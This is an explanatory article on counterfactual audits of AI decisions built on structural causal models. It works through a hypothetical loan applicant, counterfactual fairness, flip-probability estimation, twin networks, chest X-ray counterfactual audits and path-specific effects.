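# Counterfactual audits with structural causal models as a basis for gating AI decisions

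## What a counterfactual audit asks and the causal model behind it

A counterfactual audit tests whether an AI system's decision about a case would have been different if some fact about the case had been different and everything that fact does not influence had stayed the same. A structural causal model, roughly a set of equations for how each fact about a case arises from its causes, makes it possible to compute the answer. A gate is a rule that uses the result to release the decision, hold it back, or refer it to a person. Much of the published work concerns decisions about people in lending, hiring and criminal justice.

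A hypothetical loan applicant belongs to group 1 of two groups, 0 and 1, which might stand for sex, race or any other trait that a lender should not consider. She has spent five years in her job and earns 33 thousand a year. The lender's AI adds income in thousands to twice the years in the job and approves anyone who scores at least 50. She scores 33 + 10 = 43, so the AI refuses her. Would it have approved her if she had belonged to group 0?

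Her group could affect the decision even though the AI never receives it as an input. If belonging to group 1 shortened her tenure or lowered her pay, she would have had a different file as a member of group 0. The answer therefore depends on what determines tenure and income. In *Causal inference in statistics*, Pearl (2009) includes whether data can prove an employer guilty of hiring discrimination among his examples of causal questions. He argues that answering such questions requires some knowledge of the process that generated the data, and that nobody can compute the answers from the data alone.

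### The loan model

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines a structural causal model as having four parts, (U, V, F, P(U)). V is the set of variables that the model explains, and U is the set of exogenous variables, or noise, that it takes as given. F contains one structural equation for each variable in V, which sets that variable from its direct causes and its noise. P(U) is a probability distribution over the noise.

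In the loan model V contains group A, tenure J in years and income I in thousands. F contains three equations:

- A = U_A
- J = 6 − 2A + U_J
- I = 20 + 3J − 4A + U_I

U_A determines which group a person belongs to. U_J covers everything else that affects how long a person stays in a job, such as health, luck or a good manager, and U_I covers everything else that affects pay. The model's graph has arrows from A to J, from A to I and from J to I, plus one into each variable from its own noise term. Group therefore affects income in two ways. Belonging to group 1 lowers income by 4 thousand directly, and it also shortens tenure by two years, which lowers income by another 6 thousand at 3 thousand a year, for a total of 10 thousand. The graph has no cycles, so the values of the noise terms determine all the other variables. Bareinboim and colleagues therefore treat a value of U as a unit of the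 population, such as a patient, student or customer. In this model, the loan applicant is one particular setting of the noise terms.

The equals signs in F are a little misleading, because each equation runs in one direction, from cause to effect. The geneticist Sewall Wright, whose 1921 work Pearl treats as the earliest attempt at such a notation, would write the level of a symptom as a multiple of the level of a disease plus other factors. Algebra lets us rearrange that equation to make the disease a function of the symptom, so Wright added a diagram with arrows to rule out that reading. Similarly, we can solve the third equation, which relates tenure and income, for J, but a pay rise does not increase how long someone has been in the job.

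A structural equation differs from a correlation in more than direction. Each equation also stays in force when somebody changes another one, a property that economists call autonomy. The term 3J is a claim that one more year of tenure would raise pay by 3 thousand, whatever the source of the extra year. A correlation supports no such forecast because, as Pearl points out, a probability distribution does not determine how it would differ under changed external conditions. The strongest claims in a graph are its missing arrows, because a missing arrow means that the influence is zero, while an arrow allows for an influence of any size. The loan graph has no arrow from I to J, so it assumes that pay has no effect on how long people stay in a job, which many employers would dispute.

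The noise distribution belongs to the model because the equations alone describe what happens to a person with given noise and leave open how common such people are. In a model with deterministic equations, as *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) points out, every probability other than 0 and 1 comes from P(U). One simple choice allows exact arithmetic. Let half of all applicants belong to each group, let U_J take the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 with equal probability, let U_I take the values −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 with equal probability, and let the noise terms be independent. Substituting the equations into the AI's score gives

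score = 50 − 14A + 5U_J + U_I

Of the 25 equally likely combinations of U_J and U_I, 13 bring a member of group 0 to 50 or more, and only one does so for a member of group 1. The approval rates are therefore 52% for group 0 and 4% for group 1.

The noise terms in Pearl's models are real influences that nobody has measured, unlike regression residuals, which are what remains after fitting a line and are uncorrelated with the explanatory variables by construction. These unmeasured influences may well be correlated with each other. If a long illness both cuts short people's jobs and keeps their pay low, then U_J and U_I share a cause, and the loan model's assumption that they are independent is false.

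### Seeing, doing and imagining

A structural causal model gives answers to questions at three levels, which Bareinboim and colleagues, following Pearl, label seeing, doing and imagining.

Seeing means predicting from the records as they stand. In the loan model, people with seven years in the job earn 41 thousand on average and people with three years earn 25 thousand, a gap of 16 thousand. These averages are good enough to guess the income of someone who left that field blank.

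Doing concerns what would happen across people if somebody acted. An intervention sets a variable to a value by replacing its equation. For example, do(J = 7) gives everyone seven years of tenure, whatever their group, and leaves the equation for income and the distribution of the noise unchanged. Average income would be 39 thousand under do(J = 7) and 27 thousand under do(J = 3), a gap of 12 thousand. The gap in the records is 16 thousand, and the extra 4 thousand comes from the direct pay gap between the groups. It is included because, with the noise chosen above, everybody with seven years belongs to group 0 and everybody with three belongs to group 1. A lender who treated the whole recorded gap as the effect of four more years of tenure would overstate that effect by a third. The practice of representing an action by changing an equation comes from econometrics, where Bareinboim and colleagues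 trace it to Trygve Haavelmo in 1943.

For the group variable A, intervening and observing give the same approval rate, because nothing in the loan model influences both A and the other variables. The rate under do(A = 0) is 52%, the same as in the records for group 0.

The 52% is a share of a population, so it doesn't tell the refused applicant whether she would have been in that share. The model also contains members of group 0 with files identical to hers, and the AI refuses them too, on the same 43 points. But they are different people with different noise, because five years of tenure is one year below their group's average of six and one year above her group's average of four. The counterfactual keeps her noise and changes her group. Abduction infers her noise from her file, action replaces the equation for A, and prediction runs the remaining equations again. In the loan model, these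 three steps give her seven years, 43 thousand, a score of 57 and an approval.

An invented medical case from Bareinboim and colleagues shows how much the three levels can differ, even when all three are computed from one model with one set of equations. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Resistant patients nearly always show a certain symptom, and doctors usually give a drug to patients who show it. The drug helps resistant patients and harms everyone else. In the records, 74% of treated patients survive, compared with 32% of untreated ones, so the drug appears very effective. Yet if doctors treated everyone, 25% would survive, and if they treated no one, 40% would. Among the patients who went untreated and died, the drug would have saved about 2%.

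No experiment could produce the last figure, because nobody can revive those patients and treat them. Park and Lee (2026) point out in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* that a counterfactual can be defined mathematically even when no experiment could produce it. The same problem arises with the loan applicant, because the lender can observe only one course of her working life. Data from the lower levels do not make up for the missing experiment, because Bareinboim and colleagues proved that in almost every model such data do not determine the answers at higher levels.

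### Counterfactual fairness

Pearl built the structural causal model in the 1990s out of the structural equations of economics and social science, the potential-outcome notation of statistics and the graphs of probabilistic reasoning. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, then used it to say what it means for a machine-learned prediction to treat a person fairly. Write A for a protected attribute, X for a person's other recorded attributes and Ŷ for the prediction. Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for every x and a,

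P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every outcome y and every value a′ that A could take. The subscript A←a′ stands for the prediction under the intervention do(A = a′). Both sides condition on the same recorded facts, x and a, so both concern the person who actually has group a and record x. The left side is the distribution of her prediction as things are, and the right side is its distribution had her group been a′. For the loan applicant, with a record of five years and 33 thousand, the probability of approval is 0 on the left and 1 on the right. The lender's rule is not counterfactually fair.

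A counterfactual audit checks outcomes for individuals, even though equal averages under do(A = 0) and do(A = 1) would be much easier to check. Kusner and colleagues argue that averages can be equal while half the population suffers strong discrimination and the other half enjoys strong favour. Ruling out such cancelling in a given population also requires a claim about what would have happened to individuals.

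Kusner and colleagues also prove that a prediction is counterfactually fair if it depends only on variables that A does not influence. In the loan model, group influences both tenure and income, so the only inputs that meet this condition are the noise terms, which the lender would have to infer using the causal model.

Kusner and colleagues' main experiment is close to an audit in the sense used here. It used a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools to test how predictions of first-year grades would respond to a change of race or sex. They postulated an unobserved variable, the student's knowledge, that together with race and sex produces college grades, admission-test scores and first-year grades. They fitted this model, generated versions of the students with race or sex altered, and compared the predictions for the original and altered students. Changing race shifted the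 predictions of a predictor that used every field, and it shifted those of a predictor that left out race and sex by a smaller amount. Changing sex made little difference to either, which they attributed to the very weak link between sex and test scores in the fitted model. A predictor based only on inferred knowledge was less accurate, with a typical error of 0.929 against 0.873 for the predictor that used every field. Kusner and colleagues assumed that their causal model was the true one when they compared original and altered students, so the experiment shows what the method can detect if the model is right but does not test whether it is right.

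### The decision rule and the world model

That assumption matters because a counterfactual audit combines a decision rule with a world model, and the two deserve very different degrees of trust. The decision rule is the AI system seen as a function from its inputs to a decision. An auditor with access to the lender's AI can enter any tenure and income, including combinations no applicant has ever had, and read off the result without estimating anything. For example, a tenure of seven years and an income of 43 thousand give 57 points and an approval. The world model is the set of equations for how group, tenure and income arise, and the auditor can't look these up in the same way. Somebody has to assume them or estimate them from data using further assumptions.

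A small change in the world model can reverse the audit. Suppose an analyst at the lender believes that group has no influence on tenure but accepts the income equation as it stands. Under this model, if the applicant had belonged to group 0, she would still have five years in the job. Her income would rise by only the direct effect of 4 thousand, to 37 thousand, and her score would be 47, so the AI would still have refused her. The two calculations use the same file and the same AI, and differ only in the world model.

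Collecting more records does not remove this dependence. According to Pearl, the influence of the priors in a Bayesian analysis tends to shrink as the sample grows, whereas the influence of causal assumptions remains substantial at any sample size. A graph with several missing arrows often implies that certain variables are independent of one another, and data can contradict that. The loan graph joins every pair of variables by an arrow, so it cannot be tested this way. Kusner and colleagues call structural equations in general unfalsifiable, even for a researcher with experimental data on every variable, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same distributions. Once a model has passed the available tests, they recommend treating its remaining assumptions as conjecture and revising them when new measurements contradict them.

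*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) considers an outside auditor, who typically sees an algorithm's outputs but not its inputs or inner workings. Without that access, the auditor can no longer compute the decision rule's part of the counterfactual exactly.

### Audits, gates and the flip probability

An auditor has to state in advance which interventions the audit covers. For the loan these might be do(A = 0) for members of group 1, do(A = 1) for members of group 0, and a few changes of tenure or income. The result for each intervention is a flip probability, which is the probability, given what the auditor knows of the case, that the intervention would have changed the decision. The loan applicant's file is complete and the equations are deterministic, so her flip probability under do(A = 0) is 1. An incomplete file can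 give a value between 0 and 1. For example, another member of group 1 has four years of tenure and an archived file that has lost its income field. The AI would have refused this person at any income the model allows. In group 0 the same person would have scored 50 plus U_I, and three of the five possible values of U_I are enough for approval, so the flip probability is 0.6.

This quantity is close to one in a textbook by Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, which Kusner and colleagues contrast with their own definition, counterfactual fairness. The textbook quantity is the probability that the counterfactual decision differs from the actual one, given evidence that includes the actual decision. Counterfactual fairness compares two distributions, which can match even where individual decisions would flip. For example, an auditor may be unable to tell which of two equally likely kinds of person an applicant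 is. If a change of group would turn one kind's refusal into an approval and the other kind's approval into a refusal, the chance of approval is one half in both distributions, while the probability of a flip is 1.

A lender can run an audit before deploying the AI, on past applicants or on applicants generated from the model. In the loan model, 12 of the 25 noise combinations produce a different decision when group changes, so the lender would learn that 48% of decisions depend on group before the AI had refused anyone. The lender can also audit a single case after the AI has reached a decision but before the applicant hears of it, when a gate can still hold a refusal or pass it to a loan officer. Or an audit can cover decisions already in force, as when Rho and colleagues examined COMPAS, a score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. By then a gate can no longer hold the decisions,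 but the findings may support an appeal or lead to a change in the system.

A gate should require a decision to respond to changes that ought to matter and stay the same under changes that ought not to. The mathematics does not determine which changes ought to matter, so someone has to judge. For example, the lender might argue that tenure is a legitimate reason for refusal even where group membership shortened it, which would make the path from group through tenure to the decision admissible.

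Counterfactual fairness requires only that a decision stay the same when the applicant's group is changed, and Kusner and colleagues say their definition does not address how good a predictor is. An AI that refused every applicant would satisfy it. To catch that AI, the audit needs an intervention that ought to change the decision, such as giving the refused applicant two more years of tenure. Under do(J = 7), with her group unchanged, her income would be 39 thousand and her score 53. The lender's AI would approve her, so it passes the tenure test, although it fails the group test.

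## Computing a counterfactual in three steps

The refused applicant's approval as a member of group 0 came from a procedure that works for any structural causal model. Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, starts from a case with known noise u. The value that Y would have had if X had been x is whatever the equations give for Y, at the same u, once the constant x has replaced the equation for X:

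Y_x(u) = Y_{M_x}(u)

Here M_x is the model with that one equation replaced. An auditor does not know u and has only some evidence e about the case, usually a file. Getting from the file to the counterfactual takes three steps:

1. Abduction updates the noise distribution P(u) to P(u | e), the distribution given the evidence.
2. Action replaces the equation for X with X = x.
3. Prediction runs the changed equations on the updated noise and gives the probability of each value of Y.

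### The refused applicant

The applicant's file contains A = 1, J = 5 and I = 33. The tenure equation gives 5 = 6 − 2 + U_J, so U_J = 1. The income equation gives 33 = 20 + 15 − 4 + U_I, so U_I = 2. She has stayed in her job a year longer than the average member of her group, and she earns 2 thousand more than expected for someone with her group and tenure.

Action replaces A = U_A with A = 0 and leaves the other two equations alone. Prediction then works through them in causal order:

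- J = 6 − 0 + 1 = 7 years
- I = 20 + 21 − 0 + 2 = 43 thousand
- score = 43 + 14 = 57

The AI approves at 50, so the refusal becomes an approval. Her score rises by 14 points, which is the total effect of group on the score. Four of the points come from the direct pay gap, six from the extra pay that two more years of tenure bring, and four from the two years themselves, which the AI counts at two points each. An auditor who objects to only some of these paths needs to calculate the effect of each path separately.

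The auditor uses the recorded tenure and income in abduction, but must then allow them to change. Pearl illustrates the point with two sentences about the Kennedy assassination. Most people accept "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", but few accept "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have". Kennedy's death remains a fact in the first sentence, while the second leaves it open. An auditor who compared the applicant with members of group 0 who have the same file would be holding the file fixed, as the first sentence does with Kennedy's death.

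Alvarez and Ruggieri (2023), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, apply the same steps to their own loan example. A bank's classifier uses salary and account balance but not sex, and it rejects a woman with a salary of 35,000 and a balance of 7,048. Their causal model has arrows from sex to both salary and balance. The woman's counterfactual as a man has a salary of 50,796 and a balance of 13,852, and they use this counterfactual profile to look for comparable men.

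### Why the noise stays the same

If the auditor set A = 0 and then drew new values for U_J and U_I, the result would be the population's 52% approval rate for every applicant, because the calculation would use nothing from the applicant's file.

Redrawing the noise can also flip a decision when the intervention changes nothing. Suppose an approved member of group 0 has A set to 0, its existing value. With the person's own noise, the decision cannot change. With new noise, the AI refuses 48% of the time, and the audit would attribute to group membership a change that came from the random draw. The same issue arises in games of chance. *What is a counterfactual*, an introduction on the forum LessWrong, points out that a player who wonders how a game would have gone after a different move needs to know whether the die would have come up the same.

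Holding the noise fixed is justified only if the intervention doesn't affect it. The loan model counts a good manager as part of U_J. If managers treat the two groups differently, group affects U_J, and an audit that holds U_J fixed will understate how much group matters.

### When the file does not fix the noise

A second applicant belongs to group 1 and has three years in her job. Her file doesn't give her exact income, but the lender knows it falls in one of two pay bands, 26 to 30 thousand or 30 to 34 thousand, with every value from 26 to 34 thousand equally likely. The five-valued income noise used so far cannot cover this range, because it limits income for someone in her position to 29 thousand. For her case, let U_I take any value from −10 to 10 with equal probability.

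Her tenure fixes U_J at −1. The income equation reduces to I = 25 + U_I, so an income between 26 and 34 means U_I is between 1 and 9. Abduction now gives a range of equally likely values for this noise term, whereas the complete file gave a single value.

Her actual score is I + 6, between 32 and 40, so the AI refuses her at any income in the range. Under do(A = 0), her tenure is 5, her income is I + 10 and her score is I + 20, again 14 points higher. That score reaches 50 only if her actual income I is at least 30 thousand, which has a probability of one half, so her flip probability is 0.5.

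Filling in a best guess for the missing income would hide this uncertainty. The midpoint, 30 thousand, gives a counterfactual score of exactly 50 and an apparently certain flip, while a guess of 29 thousand gives no flip. The 0.5 reflects the auditor's incomplete knowledge of this woman's income. According to the model, her actual income leads to a definite decision, so a payslip would show whether she would have been approved.

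### Estimating the flip probability by sampling

Most models do not allow the answer to be worked out on paper, but an auditor can estimate it by simulation, also known as the Monte Carlo method:

1. Draw a value u from P(u | e).
2. Run the original equations and the AI on u, and note the decision.
3. Make the intervention, run the equations and the AI again on the same u, and note the new decision.
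4. Repeat N times and divide the number of draws on which the two decisions differ by N.

Writing D(u) for the decision at noise u and D_{A←0}(u) for the decision under the intervention, the estimate is

p̂ = (1/N) Σ 1[D(u_i) ≠ D_{A←0}(u_i)]

where 1[...] counts 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If the AI makes random choices of its own, as a language model usually does, those belong to u as well.

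The simplest way to draw from P(u | e) is to draw from P(u), run the equations, and discard every draw that contradicts the file. For the second applicant, the auditor keeps a draw if it has A = 1 (probability 1/2), U_J = −1 (1/5) and U_I between 1 and 9 (2/5), which is 4% of draws. Discarding the rest is acceptable because the auditor queries the AI only about the draws kept. The method fails when the file contains an exact value of a continuous quantity, since practically no draw will match it. The auditor then has to solve for the noise, as with the first applicant, or weight each draw by how well it fits the file.

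An audit with N draws and K interventions needs N × K queries to the AI per case, plus another N if the decision on record does not settle step 2. With 1,000 draws and three interventions, one applicant requires at least 3,000 queries, and 10,000 applicants require at least 30 million. A scoring formula can process these in seconds, but for a large neural network they may well take up most of the audit's computing time.

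The standard error of the estimate is √(p(1 − p)/N). At a flip probability of 0.5, it is 0.05 with 100 draws and 0.005 with 10,000. Halving the error takes four times as many draws. A small sample can miss rare flips entirely. If the true probability is 1%, 100 draws will contain no flip 37% of the time. An auditor needs about 300 draws without a flip to claim, with 95% confidence, that the probability is below 1%. Taking more draws does not correct errors in the model's equations.

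### Twin networks

If a model has a modest number of discrete variables, the auditor can calculate exactly instead of sampling. This is harder at the abduction step, because noise terms that were independent can become dependent once the auditor conditions on the evidence. In the earlier example with five-valued noise, if the lender has kept only a person's membership of group 1 and the refusal, 24 of the 25 combinations of U_J and U_I are still possible. The refusal rules out the combination in which both are at their highest, so a high U_J now makes a high U_I a little less likely. A table of 24 entries is easy to handle, but with twenty such noise terms the joint distribution could have up to 5²⁰ entries, or about 95 trillion.

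The twin network, as *"What if?" in Probabilistic Logic Programming* (2023) explains, avoids storing that distribution. The method, which Balke and Pearl introduced in 1994, duplicates every variable that the model explains and leaves the noise terms single. In the loan model, A, J, I and the decision D describe the actual world, while A\*, J\*, I\* and D\* describe the counterfactual one, and U_J and U_I feed into both. The auditor enters the evidence on the actual side and the intervention on the other. The counterfactual then becomes an ordinary conditional probability, which *Estimating Categorical Counterfactuals via Deep Twin Networks* (2021) notes that standard inference methods can compute. For the person with the two-item file it is

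P(D\* = approve | A = 1, D = refuse, A\* = 0) = 12/24 = 0.5

*Counterfactual Probabilities* (Balke and Pearl, 2013) uses a story about a party to show the effect of the shared noise. Bob comes 90% of the time when Ann comes, and stays away 90% of the time when she stays away. Tonight neither is there. Would Bob have come if Ann had? Suppose that he only misses parties Ann attends when he is angry with her, and that when angry he does the opposite of whatever she does. An angry Bob would have come tonight, because Ann stayed away. His absence therefore proves that he is not angry. This also holds in the counterfactual, so the probability that he would have come is 100%. If he instead misses those parties because he is ill or has work to finish, the probability is 90%.

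Doubling the network makes inference slower, but the slowdown is bounded. Standard algorithms take time that grows exponentially with a graph's treewidth, a measure of how densely its variables connect. *On the Complexity of Counterfactual Reasoning* (Han, Chen and Darwiche, 2022) proves that if the original model has treewidth w, its twin network has treewidth at most 2w + 1. Computing a counterfactual therefore takes at most roughly the square of the time an ordinary query takes, provided that the model is fully specified. Merging nodes can reduce the time further, as *Counterfactual diagnosis* (2019) describes for a medical application. Under do(J = 7), for example, the applicant's group is the same in both worlds, so A and A\* can share one node.

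The AI itself often makes the graph's treewidth too large for these standard algorithms. For example, if its decision depends directly on forty input fields, the treewidth is at least forty. Sampling avoids this problem because it only requires running the AI.

### Images and other rich data

Nobody can write down the equation that turns a patient's age, sex and disease into the pixels of an X-ray, so a deep structural causal model uses a neural network trained on data instead. The noise becomes a long list of numbers that represent whatever the modelled causes don't determine, such as the patient's build and posture or the machine's settings. The three steps stay the same, but abduction now means recovering that list from an existing image.

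A normalizing flow is the most similar to the loan calculation. Rearranging the income equation gives U_I = I − 20 − 3J + 4A, so every file has exactly one value of U_I. A flow is a network designed to be reversible in the same way. Running it backwards turns an image and its causes into one set of noise values, and running it forwards on those values returns the identical image. A standard flow needs as many noise values as the image has pixel values to stay reversible.

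A variational autoencoder compresses an image into a shorter code and loses the fine detail that doesn't fit. *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (Komanduri, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a pair of networks. The encoder turns an image into a probability distribution over codes, and the decoder turns a code back into an image. The encoder's distribution approximates the true distribution of the code given the image, which is too hard to compute. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises encoder distributions that are far from a standard one.

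Diffusion models learn to remove noise from images in many small steps. *Diffusion Causal Models for Counterfactual Estimation* (Sanchez and Tsaftaris, 2022) carries out abduction by running a deterministic version of this process in reverse, which gradually turns the image into something like static. This static serves as the image's noise term. For prediction, the method runs the denoising steps from the static, while a classifier that recognises the cause from the image guides each step towards the cause's new value. The strength of this guidance is adjustable, and a high setting can produce an image that differs too much from the original. The method assumes that the causal structure is known and that every variable is labelled in the training data. The experiments used only two variables, an image and its class.

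Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (2026) point out in *To do(x) or not to do(x)* that work on images also uses "counterfactual" in two senses. Some methods pass an intervention along a causal graph, and others just edit the picture. They compared three ways of choosing the values from which to generate a new image. The first changes the selected variable and holds the rest fixed, the second updates the rest using learned correlations that have no direction, and the third follows the graph. In the loan model, holding the rest fixed would leave the applicant on 43 points, while following the graph takes her to 57. Undirected correlations would lengthen her time in the job whenever her pay was raised. Ibrahim and colleagues found that following the graph can bring tangible benefits when the generated images are used as extra training data.

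### A chest X-ray audit

Ma, Quinzan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging*, audited classifiers that detect disease in chest X-rays to find out whether their predictions depend on the patient's self-reported race. They used X-rays of patients recorded as Asian, Black or White from two public collections, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. For each collection they trained 100 classifiers to recognise five conditions, including an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs.

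An encoder compresses each X-ray into a code, and another network shifts the code so that it contains as little information about race as possible. A diffusion model then generates a version of the image for each of the three groups from the shifted code. A paired t-test, which checks for systematic differences between matched measurements, is used to determine whether a classifier's predictions vary with the race supplied to the generator. The audit produces one result per classifier, so it doesn't give a flip probability for a particular patient.

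The intervention is also narrower than the one in the loan example. Ma and colleagues change race and try to keep all clinical content unchanged, so a disease that had worsened because of poor access to care would remain in the image. Their audit tests whether a classifier infers race from the image and uses it.

Ma and colleagues measured bias by the share of cases in which a classifier's expected prediction does not depend on race, and counted a classifier as biased if that share was below 0.8. They tested 1,000 classifiers on simulated data, where the truth is known. The audit flagged 96.1% of the biased classifiers and 22.0% of the rest. The 22.0% is less concerning because this group includes classifiers whose predictions depend on race in up to a fifth of cases. On the X-rays, the audit flagged 96.3% of biased classifiers for CheXpert and 95.7% for MIMIC-CXR, with false-alarm rates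 of 15.3% and 14.7%. The X-ray results are weaker evidence than the simulated ones because no true counterfactual X-rays exist. Ma and colleagues had to define bias using the generator's own codes, so a flaw in the generator could distort both the audit and the measure of bias used to check it.

They also ran several checks on the generator. Most of the scores below are AUCs, where 0.5 means a classifier does no better than chance and 1 means it separates two sets perfectly.

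| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Does a separate classifier recognise the intended race in the new images? | Yes, in 88.7% to 93.7% of them |
| Can a classifier tell generated images from real ones? | Barely: AUC 0.51 to 0.58 |
| Can a classifier trained to separate two racial groups still do so after one has been converted into the other? | AUC falls from 0.96–0.98 to 0.55–0.59 |
| Can a classifier recover race from the code? | AUC falls from 0.79–0.89 before the shift to 0.50–0.55 after it |

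All four checks concern race or realism across large sets of images, so a generator could pass them and still return a plausible X-ray of a different patient, with a slightly smaller heart or less fluid. Ma and colleagues advise having radiologists examine the generated images.

### When the inferred noise is wrong

Suppose an encoder for the loan model infers the first applicant's noise as U_J = −1 when the true value is 1. Under do(A = 0), the model then gives her five years, 37 thousand and a score of 47. The AI refuses her, and the audit misses the flip. This kind of error is easy to detect by regenerating the case with no intervention. With the wrong noise and A = 1, the model returns three years and 27 thousand, which doesn't match her file.

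Leakage is harder to catch. An encoder could store the applicant's tenure and income as her "noise", and the decoder could copy them out and ignore group. The reconstruction would be perfect for every applicant, and so would the audit result, because changing A would change nothing and no decision would flip. To rule this out, the auditor has to check that the inferred noise contains no information about the attribute, as Ma and colleagues did with the last check in the table. Leakage can also cause false alarms. On their simulated data, leaving out the step that removes race from the code led the audit to flag at least 25% of unbiased classifiers.

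A decoder can also add a smudge that changes the prediction because the diagnostic classifier classifies it as disease. Comparing the counterfactual image with a regenerated original, instead of the real one, cancels any smudges the two share, but not those that appear only on conversion, and there may be some. In Ma and colleagues' check, images regenerated with the patient's own race were almost impossible to tell from real ones, at 0.51 to 0.52, while converted images scored 0.54 to 0.58. Ma and colleagues attributed the difference to leftover features of the original group.

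A rate of changed predictions therefore needs a baseline. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) provides one in an experiment on whether classifiers use the view from which an X-ray was taken as a shortcut for detecting fluid around the lungs. The experiment had ten levels of artificial correlation between view and disease. Changing the view changed 11% of predictions when there was no such correlation and 47% when it was strongest. Performance on real images was a poor indicator of this problem, with AUCs between 0.72 and 0.84 across all ten classifiers. The rise from 11% to 47% is good evidence of a shortcut. The 11% could come from errors in the generator, from a classifier that is unstable near its threshold, or from a slight reliance on view that the classifier learned even without the artificial correlation.

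An auditor judging a whole classifier can compare the observed rate with that baseline. But a gate has to act on one patient or applicant, and a single changed prediction could be one of the 11%. Even inferring the noise exactly would not remove all doubt, because two learned models can reproduce every image perfectly and still produce different counterfactuals.

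## Which interventions are justified

The three steps work for any variable in the model, so an auditor can compute many counterfactuals that an audit should not use. For example, if the refused applicant had spent 40 years in her job, the loan model would give her an income of 138 thousand and a score of 218, although nobody in the model stays longer than eight years. The result of an intervention counts for or against a decision only if the intervention is well defined in the model, it is feasible or at least meaningful for the case, and there is a reason why the decision should or should not respond to it.

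### Interventions that nobody could carry out

An intervention on a variable is well defined if the auditor can replace the variable's equation and the remaining equations still give a single answer. "Would the AI have approved this applicant if she had been more reliable?" does not specify a well-defined intervention, because the loan model has no variable for reliability. Setting her tenure to forty years meets both conditions.

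*A Resource-Aware Structural Causal Semantics for Feasibility Analysis of Counterfactuals* (Chakraborty, Pym and Caulfield, 2026) describes a gap between the interventions a model defines and the actions somebody could take. In one of its examples, an alarm goes off too late for a human operator to abort a process, and a bad outcome follows. The model has a variable for whether the operator aborts, and setting it to "yes" prevents the outcome. The operator never had that option, but an investigator using the model might conclude that the operator could have prevented the outcome. The investigator should instead ask why there was so little time. Fast automation or a slow interface might be the cause.

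Their remedy adds a list of possible actions to the causal model. Each action has a cost and a set of conditions, which can depend on what the person taking it can observe. A counterfactual is open to a person only if it can be brought about by a sequence of actions that they are allowed to take and whose cost is within their limit. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that deciding whether such a sequence exists within a fixed number of steps is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large case.

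Feasibility matters most when the result will serve as advice or as grounds for blame. If the applicant learns that the AI would approve her after two more years in the job, she can wait and apply again. She can't act on learning that it would have approved her as a member of group 0, but an auditor can still use that result to find out what the AI's decisions depend on. If they depend on group, one reason to object is that she can't change hers. The intervention must still be well defined, and critics dispute whether it is when the group is a race or a sex.

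### Path-specific effects

Even when a change of group is meaningful, it can affect the decision through causal paths that should be treated differently. A path-specific effect is the change in the decision when an intervention acts along only some causal paths. To compute it, the auditor holds the applicant's noise terms fixed, uses the new value of the group variable A along the chosen paths, and uses its actual value along all others.

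For the paths through tenure, the tenure equation receives A = 0 and the income equation still receives A = 1:

- J = 6 − 0 + 1 = 7 years
- I = 20 + 21 − 4 + 2 = 39 thousand
- score = 39 + 14 = 53, so the AI approves

For the direct effect on income, the tenure equation receives A = 1 and the income equation receives A = 0:

- J = 6 − 2 + 1 = 5 years
- I = 20 + 15 − 0 + 2 = 37 thousand
- score = 37 + 10 = 47, so the refusal stands

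The decision to refuse the applicant passes the audit if the auditor objects only to the direct pay gap, but fails if the auditor objects to the effect of group on tenure.

*What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) gives a general definition. Let π be the set of paths under examination and o the known facts of the case. A prediction Ŷ is fair with respect to π if a change of the attribute from a to a′ along those paths has no effect on it:

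P(Ŷ(a′ along π, a elsewhere) = y | O = o) = P(Ŷ(a) = y | O = o)

for every outcome y and every pair of values a and a′. If π contains all the paths and o is the complete record, this is the same as counterfactual fairness.

The tenure route contains two paths because the AI counts both the years of tenure and the pay they bring. The table shows the results of the auditor separating these paths. Its last column gives the share of all decisions about group 1 that would change, using the five-valued noise.

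| Paths that carry the change of group | Applicant's score | Decision | Group 1 decisions that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct pay gap | 47 | Refuse | 8% |
| Years in the job, as the AI counts them | 47 | Refuse | 8% |
| Extra pay from those years | 49 | Refuse | 16% |
| Both tenure paths | 53 | Approve | 32% |
| All three paths | 57 | Approve | 48% |

The applicant needs seven more points to be approved, and it takes at least two paths together to supply them. An auditor who tested the paths one at a time would therefore find nothing wrong with the refusal, even though changing the applicant's group would reverse it. Auditors have to test the inadmissible paths together.

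### Ways of drawing the line

Full counterfactual fairness treats every path from the attribute to the decision as inadmissible. Kusner and colleagues defend it with a model in which a person's employment depends on their qualifications and on whether the employer is prejudiced, and employment in turn affects whether they default on a loan. Group membership helps predict default in that model, but only because of the employer's prejudice. A lender who used the prediction would disadvantage the victims of that prejudice a second time.

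A counterfactually fair rule could treat the applicant as someone with seven years in the job and an income of 43 thousand a year, but she would repay the loan from her actual income of 33 thousand. Kusner and colleagues accept that such a requirement may seem unfair to banks. They suggest that fair lending could increase the number of successful businesses owned by women and so reduce discrimination over time, but they offer this as a possibility to model and do not test it.

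A second difficulty is that some differences between groups may come from people's own choices. Kusner and colleagues discuss the University of California, Berkeley, which in the 1970s accepted a smaller share of female applicants than male applicants. Women tended to apply for more competitive courses. If applicants freely choose their course, they consider the resulting gap acceptable. If the university also marks women down directly, the direct path from sex to admission is still unfair. For such cases they offer a path-dependent definition, which holds a variable at its recorded value unless it lies on an unfair path.

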